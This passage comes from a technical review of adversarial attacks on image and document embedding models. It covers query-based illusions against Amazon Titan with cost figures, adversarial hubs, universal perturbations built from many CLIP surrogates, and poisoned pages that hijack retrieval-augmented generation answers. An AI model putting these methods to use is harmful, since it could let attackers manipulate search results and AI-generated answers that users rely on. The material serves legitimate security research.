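| Per success, if the averages include failures | $4.18 | $2.57 |

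A lower query limit for Titan might also explain some of the difference between the 98% and 30% success rates, since many of the searches on ImageBind would have failed if they had ended at 30,000 queries. Titan would then be less robust than it appears, and attackers who made more queries could expect to succeed more often.

None of these sums would stop a determined attacker. Someone who doesn't care which image carries the illusion may spend even less by dropping a slow search and trying another image. Time is not much of an obstacle either. If each query takes a tenth of a second, 20,919 queries take about 35 minutes and 100,000 take just under three hours.

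The price appears to have changed little. In the AWS re:Post question *Amazon Titan Multimodal Embeddings G1 model*, a customer quotes the same $0.00006 per image from Amazon's price list and notes that it doesn't depend on image size. In June 2026 the price tracker CloudPrice listed $0.00003 per image for batch processing. The batch price it listed for text was half the standard price, so the standard image price was probably still $0.00006. The batch discount is of little use for this attack because the attacker has to see each query's result before choosing the next query.

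### Does Titan descend from CLIP?

Zhang and colleagues don't know how Amazon built Titan. From the hybrid results, they conjecture that either its embeddings are at least partly based on CLIP or the hybrid attack can work beyond related encoders. Both explanations assume that starting from the OpenCLIP illusions helped the search. The plain search reached 30% without any surrogate, so CLIP isn't needed to explain most of the hybrid's 42%. The difference between the two may be due to chance, so the starting point may have contributed almost nothing.

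Titan's direct transfer rate of 3% suggests that it is not closely related to any surrogate encoder. The rate is much nearer to those between unrelated encoders in the original transfer matrix than to those between related ones. A more distant relationship is still possible, since illusions also failed on the fully fine-tuned AudioCLIP.

According to AWS, Titan accepts English text of up to 128 tokens, or word pieces, and produces vectors of 1,024 numbers by default. Radford and colleagues capped CLIP's text input at 76 tokens, so Titan can't be using CLIP's text encoder unchanged, though its image encoder could still come from CLIP. Some OpenCLIP models produce vectors of the same length as Titan's, but that length is common, so the match is only weak evidence that Titan was built from one of them.

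Titan also differs in its organic alignment, which is 0.47, compared with only 0.29 for ImageBind, which uses OpenCLIP's encoders. Further training could raise the alignment, though, so this too is weak evidence. Overall, there is little reason to think that Titan is close to the CLIP models used as surrogates, but these results can't show whether Amazon started from a version of CLIP and changed it a great deal.

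As a control, an attacker could start one set of searches from OpenCLIP illusions aimed at the right target and another from OpenCLIP illusions aimed at the wrong one. If the first set did clearly better on a few hundred images, that would show that OpenCLIP's gradients contain information about Titan. Repeating the experiment with surrogates from outside the CLIP family would show whether the advantage is specific to CLIP.

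### Other commercial encoders

Titan went on sale in November 2023. In August 2026, it was still listed on the price page for AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, the service through which Amazon sells access to AI models. By then Amazon also offered a newer image encoder, documented in AWS's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*. Google and Cohere sell image embeddings as well.

Price could matter more for some of these services than for Titan. Zhang and colleagues report that Google's Gemini Pro embedding cost $0.0025 per image at the time of their work, about 42 times Amazon's price. If an attack on it took as many queries as the one on Titan and failed attempts used the full query limit, each success would cost about $640 with the plain search and $390 with the hybrid, so the better starting point would save the attacker about $250. But Gemini's success rate can't be inferred from Titan's, and Google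 may have changed its price since.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, attacked embeddings from both Gemini and Cohere, but with a different aim. They assume that the attacker has obtained the embeddings of someone else's images and wants to find out what the images show. From a sample of images embedded by both encoders, they fit a matrix W that maps the vectors of the closed encoder into the space of an open one:

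minimise ‖E_open − E_closed · W‖²

The method then retrieves the descriptive tags closest to the converted vectors, and language models turn those tags into captions. It recovers information about the images' content from both open and closed encoders.

The simple linear map between the two spaces describes where the encoders place ordinary images, so it does not show that illusions carry over as easily. An illusion succeeds because a small, unusual change to the pixels moves the embedding a long way, and two encoders related by such a map can still respond quite differently to that change. Chen and colleagues therefore demonstrate a privacy risk for Gemini and Cohere but give no success rate for illusions on either.

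The rates measured for Titan apply only to the standard model. Customers can fine-tune it on their own data, and AWS's *Amazon Titan Multimodal Embeddings G1 model* gives a range of 1,000 to 500,000 image–text pairs for doing so. An attacker with an ordinary AWS account can query the standard model as often as they can afford, but may have no access to a customer's private version. Without that access, they would have to make the illusion on the standard model and hope it still works on the fine-tuned one, as it might if the customer used only a few thousand product photos.

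## Adversarial hubs on held-out encoders and a Pinecone search system

An adversarial hub is a single altered item that a search system returns for many unrelated queries. A spammer would find one more useful than an illusion aimed at "A photo of a teapot", which works only when somebody searches for teapots. In later work, Zhang and colleagues tested whether hubs made on three open encoders also work on a fourth. They also attacked an image search application published by Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings.

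### One image for many queries

Hubs also arise without an attacker. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few points lie unusually close to many others that they have nothing to do with, so search systems return them too often. Zhang and colleagues measured this on MS COCO, a collection of photos with five captions each, using 5,000 photos as the gallery and their 25,000 captions as queries. With ImageBind as the encoder, the most common natural hub was the top result for 102 captions. An adversarial hub was the top result for 21,136. (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, study the reverse case, a text that acts as a hub.)

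To make a hub, the attacker picks any image, collects sample queries and maximises the image's average cosine similarity with them. The Proxy Targeted Attack does this kind of averaging over several descriptions of one concept. If all embeddings have length 1, the average equals the dot product of the image's embedding with c, the mean of the query embeddings, so the attacker is aiming at a single direction, that of c. A hundred random captions were enough to estimate c, and larger samples added little.

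Aiming at c is no harder than aiming at one text, but the resulting match is weaker. A single-target illusion can in principle reach a cosine of 1 with its target. A hub cannot align fully with 100 different queries at once, and its average cosine with them is at most the length of c. If the queries were all perpendicular to one another, that limit would be 0.1. Captions are more alike, with an average cosine of about 0.22 with each other on ImageBind, where the limit for a hub is 0.454.

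A hub can succeed anyway because genuine matches aren't very close either. In ImageBind, photos have an average cosine similarity of 0.311 with their own captions, while a hub averaged 0.392 across all captions. The typical caption was closer to the hub than to the photo it describes. The margin is only about 0.08, though, much smaller than for a single-target illusion with an alignment of 0.96.

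The perturbation bound matters more for hubs than for single-target illusions. Hubs made with full access to ImageBind had an R@1 of 85.1% at a bound of 16/255 and 62.8% at 8/255. Single-target illusions on the same encoder still succeeded 93% of the time at 1/255, although they were tested against a list of labels instead of a gallery of photos.

Users would still find the correct photo, one place lower in the results. Adding a hub to the gallery reduced the share of captions for which the correct photo ranked first from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the photo was in the top ten for 79.8% of captions, almost as often as before.

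### Three surrogates and a held-out encoder

For the transfer test, Zhang and colleagues used the four encoders from the single-target experiments. They made hubs on three encoders at a time and tested them on the fourth. The table compares the results with those of hubs made directly on the target encoder. All rates are averages over 100 hubs.

| Target encoder | Closest surrogate | R@1, full access | R@1, held out |
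|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | OpenCLIP-ViT | 85.1% | 76.9% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | ImageBind | 84.4% | 76.2% |
| AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP-RN50 | 62.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | AudioCLIP | 97.6% | 0.1% |

Hubs lost only about eight percentage points on the two Vision Transformers, but on the two ResNets they were the top result for just 0.1% and 0.2% of captions, or 25 and 50 out of 25,000. Those rates are still above chance, since an image picked at random would be the top result for 0.02% of captions.

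The high rates are probably not evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar encoder. The single-target experiments left open whether ImageBind takes its image and text encoders from this same OpenCLIP-ViT model, and the hub experiments suggest that it does. Before any attack, ImageBind ranked the correct photo first for 48.4% of captions, in the top five for 72.7% and in the top ten for 81.0%. OpenCLIP-ViT's figures were 48.5%, 72.8% and 81.1%. Two different models would be unlikely to match this closely by coincidence. The two differed by up to 1.8 points in a test on bird photos, possibly because the programs prepare images differently.

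If the weights were the same, leaving out ImageBind while keeping OpenCLIP-ViT hid nothing from the attacker. The eight-point loss would then result from using the same perturbation on two ResNets as well.

### Why hubs failed on the ResNets

The failures on OpenCLIP-RN50 and AudioCLIP are more puzzling, because illusions transferred between these two models about nine times in ten in the single-target experiments. Each model was among the surrogates when the other was the target, yet the hubs hardly worked. Their median rank still averaged about 680 in a gallery of 5,000, which is better than the 2,500 for a random image.

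The Vision Transformers may have dominated the optimisation. When AudioCLIP was the target, the surrogates were two near-identical Vision Transformers and one ResNet. If all three had equal weight, the Vision Transformers contributed two thirds of the loss, and the perturbation may have mainly fitted them. The earlier ensemble, which reached 90% on AudioCLIP, had one surrogate of each kind.

The results on the Vision Transformers count against this hypothesis. When ImageBind was the target, ResNets outnumbered Vision Transformers two to one in the ensemble, and the hubs still reached 76.9%. For it to hold, the Vision Transformers would have to influence the perturbation disproportionately, perhaps because their gradients are larger. Zhang and colleagues say they left out results for single surrogates because ensembles worked better. If that is true of this pair, OpenCLIP-RN50 alone did no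 better against AudioCLIP, and the Vision Transformers in the ensemble weren't the problem.

Another hypothesis is that hubs stop working if they lose much alignment in transfer. The one transferred illusion with a published alignment on AudioCLIP kept a little over a third of the full-access average, which was still enough to beat a list of labels. If a hub on ImageBind lost the same proportion, its average cosine would drop from 0.392 to about 0.15, half that of a genuine photo and caption. For each caption, a hub also has to beat 5,000 photos, including the one the caption describes.

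This would affect the ResNets more than the Vision Transformers if the two ResNets were related but not identical. The retrieval scores, like the earlier ensemble result, support that description of the ResNets. Without an attack, OpenCLIP-RN50 ranked the correct photo first for 28.3% of captions and AudioCLIP for 18.8%. The difference between the two encoders may have been small enough for illusions to transfer but too large for hubs to.

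The number of steps might also have contributed. The hub attack ran for 1,000 steps, compared with 300 for the single-target transfer attack, so it may have overfit more to the surrogates. Overfitting could hurt transfer between the ResNets, but it would do no harm if the target had the same weights as a surrogate.

The small margin seems the most likely main cause, but none of these hypotheses has been tested directly. Zhang and colleagues could make hubs on OpenCLIP-RN50 alone, test them on AudioCLIP, and record the average cosine as well as the rank. If the hubs reached, say, 60%, the other surrogates would be the cause. If they stayed near zero with an average cosine well below that of genuine pairs, the margin would be the better explanation.

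### Hubs made by queries alone

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can look for a hub by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues adapted Square Attack, the random search they had used on Titan, and allowed 100,000 queries per hub. R@1 ranged from 0.7% to 5.0% across the four encoders. The search did best on OpenCLIP-RN50, where the hub was among the first ten results for 23.4% of captions and had a median rank of 42.

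These rates are low compared with the search's near-perfect success at changing labels on ImageBind and AudioCLIP. The length of c, 0.454, may explain the difference. When the search used all 100,000 queries against a single text on ImageBind, it reached an average alignment of 0.37. If it can get equally close to the direction of c, the hub's average cosine with the captions would be 0.37 × 0.454, or about 0.17, again roughly half that of a genuine pair. By comparison, the hub made with full access had a cosine of about 0.86 with c.

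On the ResNets, the search did better than the transfer attack, whose hubs came first for at most 0.2% of captions. The search also doesn't require guessing the target's lineage. Even 0.7% is 175 of the 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub on ImageBind. At Titan's price, 100,000 queries would cost $6, and the attacker pays only once for an image that could appear in many searches. But these hubs were only tested on open encoders. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting the search from a transferred hub as future work. That might help on the ResNets, where transferred hubs already rank well above a random image.

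### Hubs for a single concept

An image that comes up for every search is easy to notice, so Zhang and colleagues also made concept-specific hubs, which are meant to appear only in searches related to one concept. A word-based concept consists of all captions containing a chosen word. For cluster-based concepts, they divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups with similar embeddings.

When the attacker had full access to ImageBind, word-based hubs ranked first for 28.6% of their target captions and cluster-based hubs for 100%. The rates were nearly the same, 26.1% and 100%, when hubs made on ImageBind were tested on OpenCLIP. Zhang and colleagues report much weaker transfer between other pairs of encoders. If ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT share their weights, as their retrieval scores suggest, these results are also weak evidence of how well hubs transfer to unfamiliar encoders.

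The perfect score for clusters makes sense geometrically. Captions with similar embeddings have a long mean vector, so a hub can get close to all of them, and the attack becomes more like one on a single text. Captions that share a word may describe quite different scenes, but 28.6% is still surprisingly low. A universal hub already came first for 85.1% of all captions, and a hub optimised for captions with a particular word should do at least as well on most of them. The 26.1% may therefore reflect a weak method for making word-based hubs more than a limit on transfer.

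In these tests the attacker also knew which captions users would enter. In a separate experiment without that assumption, Zhang and colleagues made hubs from other datasets and tested them on MS COCO captions. Universal hubs had an R@1 of 35.8% when made from captions for MSR-VTT, a video collection, and 10.6% when made from descriptions of sounds. The figures for cluster-based hubs were 91.1% and 96.7%, respectively. An outsider may know neither the encoder nor the queries, so their success rate could be well below that in either test, at least with universal hubs.

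Concept-specific hubs also resist querybank normalisation better than universal hubs do. This defence compares every gallery item with a bank of typical queries and lowers the scores of items that match too many. On ImageBind, it cut the R@1 of universal hubs from 85.1% to zero, but cluster-based hubs still reached 95.3% because they match few of the queries in the bank. The defence also requires the operator to keep recomputing the scores as the gallery changes, which takes a lot of computation for a large collection.

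### The Pinecone application

Pinecone's database stores embeddings and finds those closest to a query. Zhang and colleagues attacked a small example application that the company publishes for finding similar images. They filled its gallery with 200 bird photos from the CUB-200-2011 dataset, one per species, then searched it with 5,724 other photos from the dataset. They made the hubs using OpenCLIP-ViT.

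| | R@1 | R@3 | R@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs in the Pinecone application | 7.5% | 21.4% | 31.7% |
| Hubs on OpenCLIP-ViT, full access | 4.1% | 34.6% | 61.0% |
| Random image in a gallery of 201 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The hubs appeared in the top five for nearly a third of searches, about thirteen times as often as a random image would. They rarely came first, but the same was true of hubs made with full access. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the modality gap is the reason, since it leaves images much closer to other images than to texts. A hub may be much more similar to a query than a caption is to its photo, yet still rank below a genuine photo of a similar bird.

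Oddly, the transferred hubs ranked first more often than the hubs tested on their own surrogate, probably because the application's encoder is worse at recognising birds. Without a hub, it ranked a photo of the right species first in 25.4% of searches, compared with 59.5% for OpenCLIP-ViT, so the hub more often had weak competition for first place.

Zhang and colleagues say that Pinecone uses an unspecified version of CLIP, and they assume that the attacker doesn't know which one. But the code in Pinecone's tutorial names the model as clip-vit-base-patch32, which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face lists as a conversion of OpenAI's public CLIP model of that name. Pinecone's *Image search* (2023), a copy of the application's documentation, names the same model and dates the last change to the code to July 2024, before Zhang and colleagues first posted their paper that December. An attacker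 who read the code could have downloaded the weights and made hubs with full access to the model, which would probably have worked better.

The test therefore doesn't attack a proprietary encoder, but it may be better evidence of transfer than the high leave-one-out rates. The large gap in bird recognition shows that the surrogate and the target were different encoders. If OpenCLIP-ViT was the model inside ImageBind, different teams trained the two Vision Transformers. The result would then suggest that hubs can partly transfer between separately trained encoders with the same architecture, which the single-target matrix couldn't show. However, the test covered only one pair of encoders and one small set of birds.

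The test has limited value as a guide to commercial systems because using Pinecone doesn't determine which encoder a system uses. In its instructions for CLIP, Pinecone tells customers to generate the vectors outside its service and upload them. Another of its example applications, a fashion search described in *Multimodal search*, uses a Google embedding model. Two companies using Pinecone could therefore differ completely in how vulnerable they are to hubs made on OpenCLIP.

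A real shop would also have far more than 200 images, and each additional genuine match makes it harder for a hub to reach the first page. But many shops let customers search by text, which was much easier to attack than image search when the attacker had a closely matched surrogate. The experiment best represents a small developer who copies the tutorial and keeps its encoder. The attack on Titan is more relevant to a company that uses a closed encoder, though that experiment didn't test hubs.

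## Using up to 64 open CLIP encoders as surrogates

The attacks described so far used at most three surrogates, although anyone can download dozens of open CLIP encoders for free. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used up to 64 and tested the resulting perturbations on nine encoders left out of that set. Instead of an illusion, its attack produces a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that an attacker can add to any image.

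An attacker has to compute such a pattern only once, and can avoid even that by downloading a finished perturbation from the project page for *X-Transfer Attacks*, which also provides a few lines of code to apply it.

### One pattern for all images

The untargeted version of the attack pushes images away from their own embeddings. It looks for a δ that solves

minimise the average of cos(E_image,k(x + δ), E_image,k(x)) over images x and surrogates k

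The untargeted version uses no text. The targeted version maximises the cosine between E_image,k(x + δ) and the embedding of a chosen text. This is the objective of an illusion, except that the same δ has to work on every image. Because δ can't be tailored to any one image, it should be harder to find than an illusion with the same bound.

Huang and colleagues bounded the perturbation at 12/255 and made one pass over ImageNet in batches of 1,024 images, which is about 1,250 steps if they used the full training set. The untargeted patterns often look like buildings mixed with fragments of nonsense text. When the surrogates were four encoders fine-tuned on satellite images, the pattern looked like satellite imagery, even when it was computed on ImageNet images. The perturbation seems to reflect what the surrogates learned, and encoders trained on similar web data may have learned much the same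 things.

### Picking a few encoders at each step

Computing gradients through 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so the method picks a few from the pool each time. It gives every encoder i a score

R_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

and takes the k encoders with the highest scores. In the untargeted attack, R_i is a running average of the cosine between altered and original images on encoder i, which is high if the encoder is hard to fool. n_i is the number of times the method has picked that encoder, and n is the total number of picks. The second term favours neglected encoders.

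Suppose the method has made 1,000 picks. One encoder has R = 0.6 and 100 picks, so it scores 0.6 + 0.37 = 0.97. Another is easier to fool, with R = 0.3, but has only 25 picks and scores 0.3 + 0.74 = 1.04. The method picks the second one. (Huang and colleagues say they also use the cosine as R_i in the targeted attack, where a high value means the encoder is already fooled. Presumably their code reverses the sign.)

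The compute needed depends mainly on how many encoders the method picks per step. With a pool of 16, a run took 0.3 GPU-days with one encoder per step, 2.3 with four and 8.0 with all 16. Picking one per step worked about as well as picking all 16. In the main experiments, the method picked a quarter of the pool at each step, or 16 of the 64 encoders in the largest pool.

Small selections may also avoid a problem with large ensembles. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that gradients increasingly cancelled out as they added surrogates, until a common optimiser stopped making progress. If 64 gradients had equal lengths and were perpendicular to one another, their average would have a cosine of only 1/8 with each of them, so a step along it would do little for any one surrogate. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by switching to optimisers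 that reduce the disagreement between gradients.

The selection rule contributes little. With the pool of 16, picking encoders at random gave an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% when picking them by score and 48.4% with a single surrogate. Random selection therefore achieved about nine tenths of the improvement, although Huang and colleagues credit the method's success mainly to their measure of which encoders are hard to fool. The objective does matter. When they gave the same pool to an earlier attack with a more specialised loss, its success rate stayed just below 50%.

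### Results on nine held-out encoders

Five of the nine test encoders are OpenAI's original CLIP models, three with a ViT and two with a ResNet. The other four are ViTs that different teams trained with modified versions of CLIP's training procedure. SigLIP computes its loss on each image–text pair separately instead of comparing the pair with the rest of the batch, CLIPA trains on shortened inputs, MetaCLIP uses differently selected data, and EVA-CLIP changes several parts of the procedure.

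For the untargeted attack, the success rate is the share of the encoder's original accuracy that the perturbation removes. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the success rate is 75%. For the targeted attack, the success rate is the share of images that receive the chosen label. All rates in the table are averages over the nine encoders.

| Encoders in the pool | Untargeted, eight datasets | Untargeted, ImageNet | Targeted, eight datasets | Targeted, ImageNet |
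|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | – | – |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 75.8% | 50.1% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 79.7% | 56.0% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 80.4% | 57.2% |

The gains shrink quickly. Going from one surrogate to 16 added 20.8 points to the untargeted average, the next 16 added 4.4, and the last 32 only 2.0. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with targeted attacks on ordinary image classifiers, using 1 to 64 surrogates. Their success rates followed

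success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the target model and other conditions. Under this law every doubling adds the same number of points, so each gain costs twice as many surrogates as the one before. The gains from X-Transfer fall off faster than that. The first four doublings added an average of 5.2 points each, the fifth 4.4 and the sixth 2.0.

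Part of this is a ceiling effect. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, an encoder that drops from 90% accuracy to random guessing gives a success rate of 89%, and the largest pool reached 87.6%. But the last doubling added only 0.6 points on ImageNet, where there was plenty of room for improvement.

The larger pools also contain near-duplicates. Three pairs of encoders in the pool of 64 are checkpoints from consecutive epochs of the same training run, and three others are versions of one large convolutional model. Sixty-four unrelated encoders might do better, but few teams have the resources to train a CLIP encoder.

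Even the last two points of the gain may not come from the number of surrogates. Only the largest pool includes MetaCLIP encoders (seven), and one of the nine targets is a MetaCLIP model. The gain is also small compared with the effect of other choices. For example, computing the perturbation on MS COCO photos instead of ImageNet lowered the average for the pool of 16 by 3.8 points.

Visible patches seem to be an exception to the diminishing returns, with success rates of 49.9%, 55.9% and 96.0% for the three pools. However, Huang and colleagues penalised patch size less as the pool grew, so the patches may have become larger.

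### ResNets are poor surrogates for Vision Transformers

Huang and colleagues also compared single surrogates by architecture. Perturbations made on ResNets transferred poorly to ViTs, while those made on ViTs could also fool convolutional encoders. Consistent with this, the selection rule picked mostly ViTs, which are generally harder to fool.

Ordinary image classifiers show half of this pattern. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a standard momentum method to make untargeted perturbations on a ResNet-50. These perturbations fooled three other convolutional networks 37% to 58% of the time, but four vision transformers only 15% to 28%.

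Training data, as well as architecture, may explain why the CLIP ResNets were worse surrogates than the ViTs. All the ResNets in the pools were trained on datasets of 12 or 15 million image–text pairs, while most of the ViTs were trained on hundreds of millions or billions. A ResNet trained on as much data might be a better surrogate. Either way, an attacker would still mostly choose ViTs, because most of the well-trained open encoders are ViTs.

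The asymmetry didn't help with illusions, which almost never transferred from OpenCLIP's ViT to the ResNets. A perturbation can disturb a convolutional encoder without moving the image towards the text the attacker wants.

### Why the untargeted rates say little about illusions

An attacker hardly needs a CLIP surrogate to cause an arbitrary error. Huang and colleagues tested a universal perturbation made on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which have no text encoder. Its average success rate on the nine CLIP encoders was 50.8%, slightly above the 48.4% for a perturbation made on one CLIP encoder. The best earlier method designed for image-text models, from *One Perturbation Is Enough* (Fang et al., 2025), reached 51.6%. An attacker can therefore cause arbitrary errors about 50% of the time without any knowledge of the joint embedding space, whereas an illusion has to move an input's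 embedding to a particular point in that space.

All nine targets are also CLIP-style models, so high success rates on them don't show that the attack would work on a commercial encoder built differently.

### Perturbations aimed at a text

The targeted results are a closer comparison. Huang and colleagues chose ten target texts, such as "A great white shark flying over a bridge", and added each in turn to a dataset's list of labels.

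The paper reports success rates only as averages over all nine encoders and ten texts, but these averages limit how low the rates for individual encoders can be. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the average was 99.8%, so no encoder can have been below about 98%. On ImageNet, even if the four encoders with relatives in the pool had been fooled every time, the five OpenAI models would have to average about 23% to bring the overall figure to 57.2%. The pool contains no OpenAI encoders, so targeted perturbations can transfer from one team's CLIP models to another's.

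The pool contains all five architectures OpenAI used, which supports the idea that illusions can transfer between separately trained encoders with the same architecture. However, the training wasn't completely separate, because several encoders in the pool were trained on LAION-400M, whose creators used CLIP to filter the image–text pairs.

CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged, so their own content probably does little to offset the effect of a detailed perturbation. The rates were lower on datasets of full-sized photos with many similar classes, such as car models (54.5%) and scenes (60.4%).

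Search results were harder to control than labels. Huang and colleagues put one altered image among 3,900 MS COCO images and used the target text as the query. With the largest pool of surrogate encoders, the altered image ranked about 168th on average. A random image would rank around 1,950th, so the perturbation clearly helped, but few users would scroll far enough to see the image. Some altered images may still have ranked first, since a few that placed very far down the results could raise the average.

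A large pool of surrogates may not always be necessary. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) presents UnivIntruder, a universal targeted attack that uses a single CLIP model. Its best success rates were 85% on ImageNet classifiers and 84% on the image search engines of Google and Baidu. Huang and colleagues didn't test commercial services.

### Which surrogates to choose

*TransferBench*, a benchmark for ensemble attacks, criticises earlier evaluations as too optimistic, partly because they ignored how surrogate choice affects transfer. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that a few well-chosen encoders bring clear gains even with plain averaging. It dropped BLIP-2 and a large DINO model from its initial pool because perturbations made on them transferred poorly. Transfer was hardest between ViTs with different patch sizes,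 so the final set of four CLIP encoders covers patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. Such small sets are common in attacks on chat models, and three of the attacks compared in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) use the same three CLIP surrogates.

Training recipes also matter, even among ViTs. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested visible patches for infrared images on four CLIP-style ViTs. Patches made on OpenAI's CLIP succeeded at least 94% of the time on that encoder but averaged 31% to 51% on the others, depending on the dataset. Patches made on MetaCLIP transferred less well, averaging 13% to 28%. In a preliminary test with rounded figures, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) found that success fell from 82% on a CLIP ViT to 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, an image encoder outside the CLIP family. An attacker with one surrogate might therefore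 lose about half their success rate, and sometimes much more, when the target comes from a different team.

### Correcting the gradient

An attacker could also try to remove the part of a perturbation that works only on the surrogate. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, estimate that part with a nearly empty image, the average of all images in the dataset plus some noise. It has almost no content, so a perturbation that fools the surrogate on it probably exploits the surrogate's own quirks. If g is the gradient of the ordinary attack and r is the gradient for this reference perturbation, the corrected direction is

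d = g − 0.9 · [max(g · r, 0) / (r · r)] · r

With g = (3, 1) and r = (1, 0), the result is (0.3, 1). The correction removes most of g's component along r and leaves the rest unchanged. The attack then adds d to its current gradient before each step.

Yu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on OpenAI's ViT-based CLIP, altering images within a bound of 8/255 and changing one word of the text. They counted an attack as successful when the correct match no longer ranked first in retrieval on the photo collection Flickr30K.

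| Attack made on CLIP's ViT | CLIP's convolutional encoder | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, image only | 13–17% | 3–6% | 5–9% |
| Best earlier method | 79–80% | 52–62% | 50–61% |
| With gradient correction | 83–84% | 62–67% | 65–70% |

The two numbers in each cell are for image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval. Unlike CLIP, ALBEF and TCL process images and texts together in shared layers, so these are among the few results for targets that aren't CLIP-style models. Some of the success comes from the changed word, since attacks on the text alone had success rates of 10% to 25% on these two models.

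The correction helped most on ALBEF and TCL, the targets least like the surrogate. For attacks made on TCL and tested on ALBEF, a similar model, it did worse than the best earlier methods, scoring 93% to 95% compared with about 98%. The correction may remove some quirks that related models share.

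## Document-retrieval encoders built on vision-language models

Nearly all the encoders in the experiments so far are CLIP models or close variants. Many newer embedding models are instead built from a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. Developers use these embedders to search reports, slides and manuals because they can read the text on a page along with its charts and tables. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) tested whether a page altered to fool one such embedder also fools another. The altered pages never did, although pages that simply looked relevant often fooled all the embedders.

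### How these encoders differ from CLIP

A vision-language model turns patches of an image into vectors and feeds them to the same language model that processes the text, whereas CLIP uses separate networks for images and text. To make an embedder, developers fine-tune the vision-language model until queries and matching pages get similar vectors. GME-Qwen2-VL-2B is a 2.2-billion-parameter embedder made this way from the vision-language model Qwen2-VL. Like CLIP, it produces one vector per page, and the search system compares vectors by cosine similarity.

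ColPali, with 3 billion parameters, keeps a separate vector for every word piece in the query and every patch of the page. Its similarity score, called MaxSim, is

MaxSim(q, I) = Σ_i max_j ⟨q_i, p_j⟩

where q_i is the vector of the i-th word piece, p_j is the vector of the j-th patch, and the brackets stand for their dot product. Suppose the query is "tea exports" and the page has three patches. If "tea" scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 against them and "exports" scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the total is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Only the best patch for each word counts, so a page can rank high even if most of it is about something else.

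Newer retrievers still use this design. Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, the main target in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), is built on the more recent Qwen3-VL and produces a vector of 320 numbers for each patch.

### One altered page among a thousand

Shereen and colleagues attacked systems for retrieval-augmented generation, in which an embedder finds pages relevant to a user's question and a vision-language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. They took a page that was irrelevant to every question, changed each colour value by at most 8/255 and added the page to the collection. The page had two jobs. It had to rank high for the target query, and it had to make the generator give an answer of the attacker's choosing. The attack therefore minimises a joint loss,

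L = 2 · L_retrieval + L_generation

where L_retrieval falls as the page gets closer to the target query, and L_generation falls as the attacker's answer becomes more likely.

The three embedders were GME, ColPali and the large ViT version of OpenAI's CLIP, each paired with three small generators. The two datasets came from ViDoRe, a benchmark for document search. One has 1,000 pages and 100 queries about AI, and the other has 1,538 pages and 52 queries about restaurant companies' sustainability reports. The transfer tests used only the first. The table gives those results for a single target query, listing the share of attempts in which the page ranked first and then the share in which it ranked in the top five.

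| How the page was made | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to the target | 100% / 100% | 53% / 93% | 73% / 100% |
| Ensemble including the target | 100% / 100% | 40% / 60% | 0% / 20% |
| Ensemble without the target | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Direct transfer from one surrogate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% / 100% | 60% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
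| Written by GPT-5 | 40% / 40% | 20% / 40% | 40% / 40% |

No perturbed page reached the top five unless the target embedder was among the surrogates. Shereen and colleagues report the two transfer settings only as averages over all targets, but there were so few trials that an average of 0.00 means none succeeded. If they left out each embedder and generator in turn, the ensembles produced 45 pages, and direct transfer gave 90 pairings of a page with an unseen embedder. Zero successes in that many independent trials would be compatible with true success rates of up to about 8% for the ensembles and 4% for direct transfer. However, these trials weren't independent, since they all used the same target query and the same five starting pages.

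The generator made no difference to retrieval. Pages made with the right embedder but the wrong generator ranked first 76% of the time, the same as the average with full access to both models.

The failures are consistent with the original transfer matrix, in which illusions almost never worked between unrelated encoders. CLIP, GME and ColPali come from three different pretrained models, so none of the surrogates was closely related to its target. The clearest evidence is from CLIP, against which the ensemble attack always succeeded when CLIP was one of the surrogates and never succeeded otherwise.

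The ensemble result is less informative for GME, because the attack barely worked even with GME among the surrogates. GME may have had too little weight in the loss. According to the printed formula, the attack adds the embedders' similarity scores without rescaling them. A cosine can't exceed 1, but MaxSim is a sum over the whole query, so it could easily exceed 10 for a query of 20 word pieces. ColPali would then have dominated the loss, which would explain why its top-1 rate fell only from 53% to 40% while GME's fell from 73% to zero. CLIP was apparently easy to fool even with a small weight.

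### Pages for every query

In the universal version of the attack, the page must rank high for any query, like a hub, and make the generator refuse to answer. Shereen and colleagues optimised each page on 80% of the queries and tested it on the rest.

| How the page was made | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to the target | 95% / 100% | 0% / 5% | 0% / 16% |
| Ensemble including the target | 7% / 33% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 4% |
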